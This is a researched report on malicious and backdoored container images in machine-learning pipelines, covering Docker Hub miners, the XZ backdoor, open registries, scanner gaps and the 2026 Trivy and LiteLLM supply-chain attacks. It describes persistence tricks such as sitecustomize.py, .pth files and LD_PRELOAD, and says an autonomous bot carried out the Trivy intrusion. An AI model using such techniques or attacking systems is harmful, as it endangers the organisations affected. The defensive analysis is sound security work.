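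In the comments on LWN's *Backdoored images downloaded 5 million times finally removed from Docker Hub* (2018), a reader wondered why anybody would use images from an account like the one that published them, then found an answer in a victim's report. A faulty firewall setting had exposed the API port of the victim's Docker server to the internet. Docker's API accepts commands to download images and start containers, and without a login it accepts them from anyone. The victim concluded that the attackers were scanning the internet for such servers to run their image on them.

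Nobody at the victim's organisation had chosen the image. The attackers used Docker Hub mainly as free storage and, as the LWN reader pointed out, could have told the server to fetch the image from their own registry. This one report shows that an image can be pulled without deceiving a user, though it does not prove that all 5 million downloads happened this way. Closing the port would have helped this victim, but advice to pick images carefully would not have.

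Later findings follow this pattern. Morag's investigation began with a single mining image, "renegadefuel/renegadefuel", that attackers were running on open Docker servers. Trend Micro found more than 150,000 pulls for "alpineos", one of the accounts linked to TeamTNT, and had already found evidence that the group got in through Docker's API. That evidence fits poorly with the MITRE catalogue, which lists TeamTNT as an example of attackers who rely on users to download and run their images.

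The 30 images Unit 42 found had 20 million pulls. Thirteen of them include "xmrig" in the image or account name, as in "021982/xmrig3". Such a name would not fool anyone looking for ordinary software, but that does not matter if the attacker starts the image. Unit 42 had begun its search after seeing attackers deploy miners from Docker Hub on cloud systems.

Most pulls also appear to have earned the attackers very little. Unit 42 estimated that the images had mined about $200,000 worth of cryptocurrency, by extrapolating from the half whose mining pools publish earnings. That is one cent per pull, compared with just under two cents for the 2018 images. Many pulls may have come from the same machines, since the count rises each time a server downloads an image again after a cleanup. Researchers who download images to study them also add to the count.

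Pull counts are no better a guide to which images are safe. Gadhave lists a low count as a warning sign, but nearly 60% of Qualys's 34,000 images had fewer than 1,000 pulls, and the 64 cryptomining images from 2021 had counts far too high to be flagged.

### The XZ Utils backdoor in Debian images

In 2025, the security company Binarly found a famous backdoor in official images of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. These images are malicious under the definition in the first section, although Debian included the code unknowingly. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found no malware in official images, which scanning companies usually treat as the safe choice.

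XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A developer using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for almost two years, gained its maintainer's trust and then added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in late March 2024. By then several Linux distributions had shipped the affected versions in their development releases, and container images built from those releases contained the backdoor too.

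More than a year later, Binarly had collected nearly 15 TB of Docker images and was testing tools that look for the technique the backdoor uses to hijack other functions. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) lists 12 Debian images that still contained the backdoor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the investigation began when Binarly detected malicious code in a customer's environment and traced it to images from Docker Hub, which would mean that at least one organisation was using them.

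Binarly then looked for images built on those 12. Their manifests list the infected layer, but Docker Hub has no way to search for images by layer. Binarly could not check all of the nearly 12 million repositories, so it made a list by hand, partly from Google searches for the hash, and found 24 more entries. Two of these are tags with the same digest, which leaves 23 different images and a total of 35 including the original 12. (It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* mistakenly counts 35 in addition to the 12.) The true number is probably higher, because Binarly did not search for images built on the 23 or for affected images from other distributions.

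Eight of the inherited images are versions of "makepad/opencv", which packages the computer-vision library OpenCV. Others contain the statistics language R and software for neuroscience, and one runs build jobs for GitHub. Four of the affected tags were the newest in their repositories, so anyone who picked the latest version there got the backdoor.

The backdoor sits in liblzma, a library that the OpenSSH server loads on affected systems. It alters the server's check of a login key so that the holder of one particular private key can run commands as administrator. An attacker needs that key, a container that runs the SSH server, and a network route to it. A container that runs only a training script has no SSH server, so the backdoor does nothing there. Some training jobs that span several machines run an SSH server in each container, because MPI, a system for distributed computing, often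 starts its processes over SSH. Even then, the attacker would have to reach the cluster's internal network, and only the people behind the backdoor are likely to have the key.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the images. Haruyama (2025) reported ten of them to Debian's bug tracker in *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, and the cloud team closed the report the same day because other people maintain the container images. Those maintainers decided to leave the images in place. One of them, Tianon Gravi, cited the "wafer thin vectors of attack" and the images' age, and pointed out that the images came from development releases that nobody should use in production. The Hacker News quotes the maintainers as keeping them as a "historical curiosity".

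Binarly accepted that users should choose newer images but objected to leaving a backdoor publicly available when somebody might be able to reach it over a network. Unlike Debian, Arch Linux removed its affected container images from its download servers, according to *The xz package has been backdoored*. Gravi's point about the attack is sound, but his point about age has a weakness. Debian's affected images have dated tags, such as "trixie-20240311", which people choose precisely to keep an old base. A team that named "trixie" would have received a repaired image the next time it forced a check for a newer base, while a team that had pinned "trixie-20240311" would have kept the backdoor indefinitely.

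Removing the Debian images would have made that team's next fresh download fail, which would at least have prompted someone to investigate. It would not have fixed the images that others had already built on them. Ordinary vulnerability scanners can help here because the XZ backdoor has a CVE entry and scanners can recognise the affected version numbers, but few malicious images are so easy to identify.

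### Private registries open to the internet

Many organisations run an internal registry that anyone can reach without logging in, so an attacker does not need a stolen credential. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) covered 8,076 private registries that were open to the internet, many of which would probably have let an outsider replace images.

Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro got a similar number when they scanned all public IPv4 addresses in the survey behind the ATLAS case study. Their paper, *Silent Sabotage*, reports 8,817 open registries and concludes that 6,259 of them (71%) accepted uploads. They inferred what each registry would allow from its replies to different types of web request.

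They also cite an independent researcher who found 4,569 open registries and successfully uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of them (81%). This is better evidence that the registries accept changes from strangers, but it does not show how many also let strangers move existing tags, or how many were in active use. Some may have been abandoned, or set up by researchers as decoys.

Oliveira and Fiser examined the contents of 3,579 registries and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different AI models. Their 2023 survey, *Exposed Container Registries*, had found no AI images. Part of the increase may come from a wider search, since the earlier survey covered only registries hosted by cloud providers, although it still included over 20,000 downloaded images and more than 9 TB of data. Trend Micro also says that the number of exposed registries has doubled since 2023, but Dahlmanns and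 colleagues counted 8,076 in their study, which makes such rapid growth doubtful.

Some of the open registries belonged to companies that sell AI surveillance to cities. Their images contained models and services for recognising faces, inspecting traffic and monitoring crowds. An attacker who tampered with such a model could make it misread certain scenes. Nearly half of the models that Oliveira and Fiser found were in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. ONNX has no built-in signature to show who made a file or whether somebody has changed it, and the model's weights can be read and edited. However, a cluster that requests the image by its original digest would not run an altered model.

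Oliveira and Fiser believe that they found the surveillance companies' registries before any attacker used them, though it is hard to see how an outsider could be sure. If somebody had replaced an image a month earlier, the replacement would still have had a valid manifest and matching hashes. A malware scan could reveal a known miner, but slightly altered weights would look like any others. Comparing the image's digest with the one recorded at build time would reveal either change.

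## Studies of how machine-learning images are built

Researchers have collected thousands of Dockerfiles and tried to build them, mostly to learn why images are so large and slow to build. Although they were not looking for attacks on training jobs, their results show how often teams build images, whose code goes into them and how hard the finished images are to check, all of which affect an attacker's chances of success.

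### Building and rebuilding training images

Jebari and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of machine-learning images. They started from a catalogue of 31,066 Python repositories and kept projects that were still public, had changed recently and covered every step from acquiring data to making predictions. Removing tutorials and unrelated files left 1,993 Dockerfiles from 392 projects. They sorted these Dockerfiles into five roles by reading the base image, the start command and the scripts involved.

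| Role | What the container does | Dockerfiles | Median image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs training or fine-tuning jobs | 307 | 17.25 GB |
| Inference | Serves a trained model | 632 | 1.72 GB |
| Sandbox | Gives developers an interactive environment | 581 | 7.93 GB |
| Infrastructure | Manages clusters, cloud resources or build pipelines | 283 | 1.50 GB |
| Template | Serves as an example to copy and adapt | 190 | not built |

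They excluded the templates and tried to build the latest version of each of the other 1,803 files. Of these builds, 739 (41%) succeeded. The sizes in the table come from those 739 and are uncompressed, so the downloads would be smaller.

A team that finds an implanted image would normally rebuild a clean one from source, but if its Dockerfile no longer builds, it must first repair the file or find an older image that it still trusts. Teams that build every day would notice a broken Dockerfile sooner, so their failure rate is probably lower than 59%.

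Jebari and colleagues also counted the commits in the history of the 307 training Dockerfiles that would force a rebuild because they changed either the Dockerfile or a file it copies into the image. Of 387,639 commits, 178,876 (46.2%) would force a rebuild. In 96.8% of these, only the copied files had changed, and the most common reason was experiments with models, settings or data. Projects with long histories weigh heavily in the 46.2% figure, and the share for the median training Dockerfile was 19.5%. Neither share measures actual builds, since many projects don't build after every commit.

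Jebari and colleagues treat rebuilds as lost time, but rebuilds also help attackers. A team that makes ten commits a day and builds an image whenever a commit requires one would push about two new images a day at the median rebuild rate, and between four and five at the pooled rate. A single malicious push is easy to miss among these. Frequent builds also give a malicious base image more chances to get in. A build machine without a stored copy of the base image looks up its tag at every build, so an attacker who controls the tag for one day would probably get a malicious base into this team's images, but probably not into those of a team that builds four times a year.

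Large images are also slow to inspect. *Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker* covered 406 open-source projects, and the median number of files per image ranged from about 50,000 to 90,000, depending on the project type. Someone inspecting such an image would have to find an intruder's program among all of these files.

Layers can make inspection quicker, because an inspector can skip any layer whose hash they have already checked. This works poorly if a Dockerfile copies in the team's code before installing the packages, because every code change then produces a new package layer. Jebari and colleagues estimate that a change to a copied file typically forces a project to redo about 70% of its build work.

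A rebuilt layer usually has a new hash even if the packages are the same. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built working images from 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles. Only 2.7% of those images were byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build set-up raised that share by 18.6 percentage points, but 78.7% still differed. Besides timestamps, the main causes were leftover caches, logs, documentation and package versions that the Dockerfile did not pin. A team that rebuilds a suspect image and compares the digests will therefore nearly always find a difference, whether or not there is an implant.

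### Which base images projects use, and how much they contribute

Ubuntu was the most common base image in the 406 projects, followed by CUDA and Python. TensorFlow, PyTorch and Alpine were also common. The ranking groups images by name, regardless of publisher, so it does not show how many projects use NVIDIA's own CUDA images or get them from NGC.

Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, collected 11,470 Dockerfiles from a large industrial firm and grouped them by purpose, using descriptions written by a language model. One group contained 262 files for developing and running machine-learning models. Python was the most common base image in this group, with a share of only 24%. The largest base image in the collection, at 10.75 GB, combined PyTorch and CUDA.

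The public projects and one industrial firm in these studies may not resemble a frontier AI laboratory, which might maintain its own base images and use build tools that work differently from Docker's. Jebari and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to closed-source projects or to companies that keep all their code in one repository.

People who worry about the supply chain of training images often point to the large base images that NVIDIA and others publish. Measured in bytes, these are a minor part. In the training images that Jebari and colleagues built, the base contributed 20.8% of the size and the project's own layers the rest. Applied to the median image, the split looks like this:

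```text
base image        17.25 GB × 0.208 ≈  3.6 GB
project's layers  17.25 GB × 0.792 ≈ 13.7 GB
```

This is only an illustration, since the 20.8% describes training images as a group, not the median image. Most of the 13.7 GB comes from RUN instructions, which typically install packages. The median RUN layer in a training image was 470 MB, compared with 173 MB for layers of copied files.

The project's layers can include code that other people wrote. In the example Dockerfile from the first section, CUDA comes with the base image, and the project's layers add PyTorch through pip, Python's package installer. If the team started from a ready-made PyTorch image instead, the base would make up far more of the bytes. The team would still be running other people's PyTorch and CUDA code, and the main difference would be who had packaged it.

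A layer's size is a poor measure of how much trust it requires, because code in any layer can take over the whole container. Python runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` at start-up if it finds one on its import path, so a few lines in a package layer could run before every training script. A base image can set the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load a chosen library into nearly every program that starts. Setting the variable adds no files, and the library can be tiny. The XZ backdoor was also in a single small library.

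It is useful to ask who can change a layer and how many images would receive the change. Package installation gives attackers many ways in because a typical image has hundreds of components. A base image offers fewer, but compromising one can affect every team that builds on it.

### How far a base image spreads

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, tried to measure this reach. Their system, ChimangoScan, listed 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories and compared the layers of the most popular 44% to work out which images build on which. It then gave each image an exposure score:

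```text
exposure(I) = pulls of I + pulls of every image that builds on I
                           and that I "owns"
```

An image's owner is whichever has the most pulls among the image itself and all the images beneath it. The rule prevents the same downstream pulls from counting towards several bases. Here is an example with four invented images:

| Image | Built on | Own pulls | Owner | Exposure |
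|---|---|---|---|---|
| linux | nothing | 100 | linux | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| cuda | linux | 300 | cuda | 300 + 20 = 320 |
| trainer | cuda | 20 | cuda | 20 |
| website | linux | 50 | linux | 50 |

The "trainer" image builds on both "cuda" and "linux", but only "cuda" is credited because it has more pulls. If somebody puts malicious code in "linux", all four images will contain it once the other three are rebuilt. Together they have 470 pulls, but the exposure score for "linux" is only 150. Kapelinski and colleagues use exposure to decide which images to scan first, which is sensible, but it can understate the damage from an attack on a low-level base.

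The score also has the weaknesses of pull counts, which do not measure the number of users. It covers only Docker Hub, so it excludes downloads from NGC. If a company copies a CUDA image to its internal registry and a thousand jobs use the copy, Docker Hub might record a single pull.

Alpine came first in the ranking, with 11.8 billion pulls of its own and roughly 71 billion more from images built on it. Kapelinski and colleagues also traced how known flaws pass from one image to another. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, was present in 23,013 of the images they scanned, and 1,129,391 images built directly or indirectly on them inherited it, about 49 for each scanned image with the flaw.

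Malicious layers would spread the same way, but probably not as far, because many unrelated base images contain zlib, while an attacker who took over one base would reach only the images built on it. However, the count leaves out all private images and the less popular repositories that ChimangoScan had not yet examined.

Changes to a base image also take time to spread. According to the survey *Docker under Siege (2025)*, about half of the images that build on another image started from an outdated version of it, typically less than a month behind. About 70% were outdated compared with the newest version available, with a median lag of more than five months. Slow updating protects a team from a malicious base image that the publisher removes within days, but if the team has already built on the malicious version, it keeps that version in use for months after the repair.

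A Dockerfile that names its base image by tag can bring in a new base at each rebuild, even if the file itself is old. In the company that Hösl and colleagues studied, the median Dockerfile had not changed for 838 days.

### What vulnerability scanners find

Kapelinski and colleagues scanned the latest image from each of the 52,895 repositories with the highest exposure, which account for 84.7% of all recorded pulls. They used six open-source scanners, three of which look for known vulnerabilities. At least one of the three found a vulnerability in 96.3% of the images, and 93.4% had one rated critical. Images with high exposure were neither better nor worse than the rest, so a base image's popularity is little indication of how well its publisher maintains it.

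The three scanners together reported 80.7 million distinct combinations of image, package and vulnerability. Only 2.7% of these were found by all three, while 66.8% were found by just one. The scanner that found the most reported 66.9% of the total.

The scanners rely on different databases, which explains some of the disagreement. Trivy, one of the three, also failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies of it were competing for the same cache. These failures ruled out three-way agreement on those images. If the findings were spread evenly over the images, excluding the failed scans would raise the 2.7% to about 3.4% at most, so the failures account for little of the disagreement.

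The three scanners look only for known flaws, so they miss newly written malware. This is a bigger problem for finding implants than the scanners' disagreement. None of the other three tools searches for malware either. The median image in the study had 885 vulnerability findings, counting a flaw once for each scanner that reported it. If an intruder added a new program to such an image, the next scan would still report 885 findings. A pipeline that blocks images with new critical vulnerabilities would let this one through, even if it ran all three scanners.

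An inventory of the image's contents is somewhat more useful. Syft, one of the six tools, lists software components and found a median of 205 per image. A team could compare the lists from two successive builds and investigate any unexpected packages. This would reveal a mining package that an intruder installed in the ordinary way, but a program copied in as a loose file might not appear on the list.

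TruffleHog, which searches for passwords and keys, flagged 76.9% of the images. Kapelinski and colleagues checked 1,100 of its detections by hand and found three that looked like working credentials. Most of the rest were harmless strings such as package checksums, test keys and examples from documentation. An administrator who has dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real credential too, even one that allows pushes to an internal registry and would be very valuable to an attacker.

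### Tags, digests and base images that disappear

A digest in the FROM line protects a build from a moved tag. Nobody seems to have published the share of machine-learning Dockerfiles that use one, and the figures for related practices are only a rough guide. Hösl and colleagues found that 29.4% of the company's Dockerfiles installed operating-system packages without pinning the version. They also cite an earlier study of more than 70,000 Dockerfiles on GitHub, in which missing version numbers were the most common fault. A team that doesn't pin package versions is unlikely to look up a 64-character digest for its base image, but this is a guess.

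Teams that do fix versions often fail to update them. *Meta-Maintanance for Dockerfiles (2023)* examined repositories whose Dockerfiles had named exact package versions. 18% had updated any of them, and 37% had not. In the other 45%, the project was dormant or the Dockerfile with the fixed versions was gone. Digests would probably become outdated too unless a program updated them.

The Office of the Public Guardian, a British public body, requires its developers to specify Docker images by digest where possible and uses a tool called Renovate to keep the digests current. This removes most of the manual work that Docker warns about, but a tool that looks up the newest digest behind a tag will also pick up the digest of a malicious image. The arrangement helps against malicious updates if someone reviews the change or if the team waits a week or two before accepting it, so that others have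 time to discover the problem.

NVIDIA deletes old CUDA image tags after a set time. A Dockerfile that names a deleted tag fails at its first line unless the build machine has a stored copy of the image. Using a digest instead of a tag does not help if the registry no longer has the image. The team then has to move to a newer CUDA version, which may not suit its code, or find the old image elsewhere. Somebody in a hurry might use a stranger's copy from Docker Hub, and an attacker could publish one for that purpose. Teams can avoid this by keeping a copy of each base image in their own registry.

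Even an image that remains available can stop working as a base. In April 2022 NVIDIA replaced the key it uses to sign its CUDA software packages (not its container images). Older CUDA images contained only the old key. When a Dockerfile built on one of them ran `apt-get update`, the package manager could not verify NVIDIA's package list, and the build usually stopped. Users had to install the new key, remove NVIDIA's package source or move to a newer base image. Those who had pinned an older image by digest were certain to be affected, because their builds kept using the image with the old key.

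The failure rate that Jebari and colleagues measured combines failures of every kind, so it does not show how many projects were affected by deleted tags or the new key.

### Downloads after the container starts

A digest fixes the contents of an image but not what its programs download later. In *Uncontained Danger* (2025), Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis studied this by running Docker Hub images and recording their network traffic. Their system, DockerGym, monitored each container for two minutes on its own isolated network. Of the 200,000 images they started with, 173,683 ran consistently enough to compare.

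With standard start-up options, 23,189 images (13.4%) contacted the public internet and 10,188 (5.9%) looked up a public domain name. The most common domain was npmjs.org, the main source of JavaScript packages, and GitHub was also among the top five. Some containers downloaded programs or updates, while others only exchanged data with an online service, so the 13.4% does not measure how many images fetch new code. It could also understate internet use, because many programs do nothing without the right settings and some would make contact only after the two minutes ended.

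In the same run, 82 images looked up domains that anyone could register, so an attacker could take control of the other end of the connection. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues registered four such domains, which three of the images used, and recorded which machines contacted them over two months. After filtering out automated scanners, they counted 311 different machines. They closed every connection without sending anything back, so they did not show that a hostile reply would have given them control of a container.

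The paper's example Dockerfile fetches a program with `RUN git clone`. This download happens when the image is built, although the paper describes it as happening whenever somebody starts the image. The downloaded files become a layer with its own hash, so an attacker who later changes the GitHub repository affects the next build but not containers started from the existing image. The image's digest covers these files, but not files that the program downloads while it is running.

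Tsoukaladelis and colleagues do not give a separate figure for machine-learning images, but many training containers download a dataset or a pretrained model when they start. Jebari and colleagues recommend this to make images smaller. They found seven commits that moved datasets out of training images and five that moved model weights out of inference images. The image's digest then no longer covers the data or the weights, so an attacker who can alter the storage that holds them can sabotage a model without touching the registry.

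The team can close this gap by writing the expected hash of each download into the start-up script and having the script reject any file that does not match. If the script is part of the image, changing those hashes also changes the image's digest.

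## Reported attacks that used container images

Attackers have run malicious containers on machine-learning clusters since at least April 2020. In the early cases, they used clusters that accepted jobs from anyone, so they didn't need to trick a user into pulling an image or tamper with one the victim already used. In 2026, attackers took over the accounts and build systems of legitimate publishers and released malicious versions of images that people already trusted. These compromised images are a more serious threat than the earlier attacks to a training team that has closed its cluster to outsiders.

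### Miners on Kubeflow clusters

Kubeflow is an open-source platform for running machine-learning tasks on Kubernetes. Users start notebooks (interactive programming sessions, each in its own container) and longer jobs from a web dashboard. By default, the dashboard accepts connections only from inside the cluster, and users reach it through a tunnel. According to Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk*, some users gave the dashboard a public address, probably for convenience. Anyone on the internet could then start containers on their clusters.

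In April 2020, Microsoft's cloud security service detected the same suspicious public image on tens of clusters. The image was called "ddsfdfsaadfs/dfsdf:99", and its layers showed that it ran XMRig, the Monero miner also found in the Docker Hub scans. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, so Microsoft concluded that the attackers had got in through it. Many also had a namespace (a named subdivision of a cluster) called "anonymous", the name that Kubeflow suggests to new users.

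An attacker with access to the dashboard can start a notebook from any image, including one that contains no notebook software. They can also open a real notebook and run Python code that starts another container in Kubernetes, because the notebook's account has permission to do this by default. Microsoft mentions this account in its summary of the attack, which suggests the attackers started at least some of the miners from notebooks. It is unclear how much the miners earned or whether the attackers also copied data.

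An administrator who listed the running images would probably have noticed a name like "ddsfdfsaadfs". A year later, attackers used images that would have aroused no suspicion. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reports that TensorFlow containers appeared on various clusters at the same time in late May 2021. The containers used "tensorflow/tensorflow:latest" and the GPU version, "latest-gpu", which were genuine images from the official Docker Hub account of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework.

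The attackers had again found open dashboards. They used them to create Kubeflow pipelines, which are series of steps that each run in a container. The configuration of a step names both the image and the command to run in it. Much simplified, with a description in place of the real command, a malicious step looked like this:

```yaml
image: tensorflow/tensorflow:latest-gpu
command: ["sh", "-c", "fetch a miner and start it"]
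```

Kubernetes runs this command instead of the image's own start command, and the image stays unchanged. Each cluster received at least one container that mined on the CPU with XMRig and one that mined on the GPU with Ethminer. Another TensorFlow container collected information about the hardware beforehand. The official GPU image was convenient because it already contained the CUDA software that a GPU miner needs. Weizman inferred from the simultaneous start that the attackers had scanned for open clusters in advance and kept a list. The attack was still spreading when he published his report, and he gave no total for the affected clusters.

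Checks on the image alone would not have detected the attack. The digest matched the real TensorFlow image, a malware scan would have found nothing, and any publisher signature would have remained valid. A list of approved images would probably have included TensorFlow, since it is common on machine-learning clusters. Pinning the digest would not have helped, because the attackers wrote the job description themselves.

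Weizman's list of warning signs includes the digests of the two TensorFlow images, but these would also match every harmless job that used the images. His recommendation to check the start commands of TensorFlow containers is more useful. This can expose a crude miner, but training commands vary from job to job, and a command like "python train.py" doesn't show what the script does.

TeamTNT seems to have worked more like the attackers of 2020. Trend Micro's evidence suggests that the group itself started its malicious Docker Hub images on open Docker servers.

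### The malicious Trivy images of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers published versions of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, that scanned images as usual while stealing the credentials that build pipelines use to reach cloud services and push images. Many teams run Trivy in these pipelines to check new images, so it may have access to those credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated build jobs on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. The Hacker News (2026) attributes this first intrusion to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some and did not revoke the old ones all at once. The project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem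 supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that an attacker with a still-valid token could have read the new credentials during the few days the replacement took.

On 19 March the attackers used a compromised service account to release Trivy 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step for build jobs, to malicious code. Aqua Security reports that it identified and contained the attack about three hours later, but the attackers still had access. The table shows what happened on Docker Hub, with most of the times from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and the start of the last wave from the advisory:

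| Time (UTC) | Event on Docker Hub |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 18:24 | Attackers publish 0.69.4 and point "latest" to malicious content |
| 19 March, 22:20 | Aqua deletes the 0.69.4 image |
| 20 March, 03:26 | Attackers point "latest" to malicious content again |
| 22 March, 15:43 | Attackers begin to publish 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, and "latest" moves to 0.69.6 |
| 23 March, 01:26 | Aqua deletes both images |

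GitHub lists no exposure between the evening of 19 March and the afternoon of 22 March, but Docker considers anyone who pulled "latest" at any point in that time to be at risk. Docker runs the registry and can see when tags move, so a team that pulled "latest" on 21 March should assume the image was malicious. It is unclear which image the team would have received, because Docker lists only three malicious digests and does not match any of them to those days.

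The attackers made version 0.69.4 with the project's own build system. They changed the release job to download malicious source code from a lookalike web address, and switched off a check on the finished program. The pipeline then distributed the result through its usual channels, including Docker Hub, GitHub's container registry and Amazon's public registry. The malicious code never entered the project's main branch, so reading the source there would not have revealed it.

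The attackers bypassed the build system for 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, pushing the images directly to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials. GitHub had no releases or tags with these version numbers. Burckhardt (2026), a researcher at the security company Socket, reported the mismatch on 22 March, while the "latest" tag on Docker Hub still pointed to 0.69.6. The same comparison would not have exposed 0.69.4, which had a GitHub tag.

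The attackers used Aqua's credentials, so Docker Hub could not distinguish their pushes from Aqua's. MITRE's proposed detection for T1525 would fail in the same way against an intruder who steals the pipeline's account. Checking signatures might not have helped with 0.69.4 either. The advisory lists a malicious object labelled "0.69.4-signature", which suggests that the hijacked pipeline signed the image as it would any release, although the advisory does not explain the entry.

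When the malicious program ran, it started the real scanner and the credential stealer side by side. The stealer searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and registry logins, encrypted what it found, and sent it to "aquasecurtiy.org", a misspelling of Aqua's name. Docker warns that some common ways of running Trivy give its container access to the Docker socket, the file programs use to control Docker on the host. That access is practically the same as administrator access to the machine, so Docker advises treating the whole host as compromised.

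According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Paul McCarty was the first to warn about 0.69.4. A vulnerability scanner would have had no basis for flagging the image at the time. The US National Vulnerability Database published the attack's entry, CVE-2026-33634, at 22:16 on 23 March, about 21 hours after Aqua had deleted the last malicious images. A scanner that relies on that database could have found copies left on people's machines, but could not have prevented the downloads.

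Jobs that named a Trivy image by the digest of an earlier, clean version were safe. The number of people who ran a malicious image and the identity of the attackers are unknown. The stealer is labelled "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a criminal group that attacks cloud systems, and its methods resemble the group's earlier work. Aqua Security finds the attribution plausible but notes that the name could be a deliberate false lead.

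### From Trivy to the LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway that lets programs use language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March, the day after Aqua deleted the last malicious Trivy images, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company's build pipeline used Trivy for security scans and that the company believes the attack began there. The Python security advisory on Openwall (2026) gives the same cause.

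BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the researcher Rami McCarthy connected the attack on Trivy to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a commercial build service. The theft from LiteLLM shows what a hijacked scanner can lead to, but it isn't a proven result of a malicious image, because it is unconfirmed whether the pipeline ran Trivy as a container image or as an ordinary downloaded program.

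The malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of Futuresearch discovered the attack after the package crashed inside a code editor. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that, besides stealing credentials, the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters by starting a container with extensive privileges on every node.

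LiteLLM says that users of its official container image were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. The attackers had altered the LiteLLM package itself, so pinning its dependencies would not have protected an image that installed the newest LiteLLM from PyPI. The official image apparently takes LiteLLM's code from the project's own source, which the attackers had not changed. The company also compared 20 earlier official images with the source code and found nothing malicious.

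People who built their own images during the attack were at risk if their Dockerfile left out the version number. These are two ways to write the same step:

```dockerfile
RUN pip install litellm            # the newest version on the day of the build
RUN pip install litellm==1.82.6    # the last version before the attack
```

The unpinned line put the malicious package in an image layer, where it stayed after PyPI removed it. A rebuild could reuse the cached layer, so a team had to rebuild without the cache and replace the old image in its registry. The example Dockerfile in the first section installs PyTorch without a version number and would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

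Version 1.82.8 also contained a ".pth" file, which Python reads at start-up. The malware therefore ran every time Python started in the container, even if the training script never used LiteLLM. Some teams may not have known they had the library, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, can install it.

The attack appears to have reached many organisations. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the company Hudson Rock analysed 153 GB of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. The number of companies breached may be lower, because a domain such as Amazon's cloud service could appear in the data if a victim was one of its customers.

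The campaign also targeted KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx that checks configuration files for security mistakes. Aqua Security, which wrongly describes KICS as its own product, mentions an attack on the tool's GitHub action, but an attacker can take over a GitHub action without touching the container images. ITPro quotes a researcher who includes both KICS and Docker Hub in the campaign, but the Trivy images alone would explain the mention of Docker Hub. Neither account establishes whether the attackers also overwrote KICS images.

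### The malicious LiteLLM images of October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM made its releases harder to tamper with. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists immutable Docker tags, signed images, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. On 21 October 2026, attackers still managed to release a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the company's new pipeline, which "built, signed and published" it (LiteLLM, 2026). This time the official container images contained the malware too.

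The attack began with an old mistake, according to the company's investigation, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises. In May somebody had committed a file with the master key of an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to extract a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner, and then used the owner's access to steal the tokens of two engineers. (Early news reports say that the tokens came from the logs of another internal system, but LiteLLM has since said that some of its first statements were wrong.)

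LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing safeguard that same week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The safeguard might otherwise have stopped the attacker, who started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The official source code for 1.107.0 was clean, but the modified pipeline took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. A careful check could have found the lookalike name in the image's build records.

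The Docker Hub tags "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. Immutable tags prevent an attacker from replacing an existing version, but 1.107.0 was new, and tags such as "latest" are useful only if they can be moved to newer images. LiteLLM's enterprise customers, who used a private registry, were not affected.

Under Kubernetes' default pull policies, a job that named "latest" would have fetched the malicious image only if its container started during those two and a half hours. If the job named "main-stable" or "main-latest", a node with an older stored copy would have kept using that copy, but a node that first downloaded the image during the attack would have kept running the malicious version long after it was removed from the registry.

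TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) describes how the attackers added three files to Python's library folder, including a ".pth" file and a "sitecustomize.py", so that the malware ran whenever Python started. They did not change LiteLLM's application code. Even using pip to check the installed version would have run the malware. Part of it checked for new instructions every hour and could download and run more Python code, which the image's digest would not cover.

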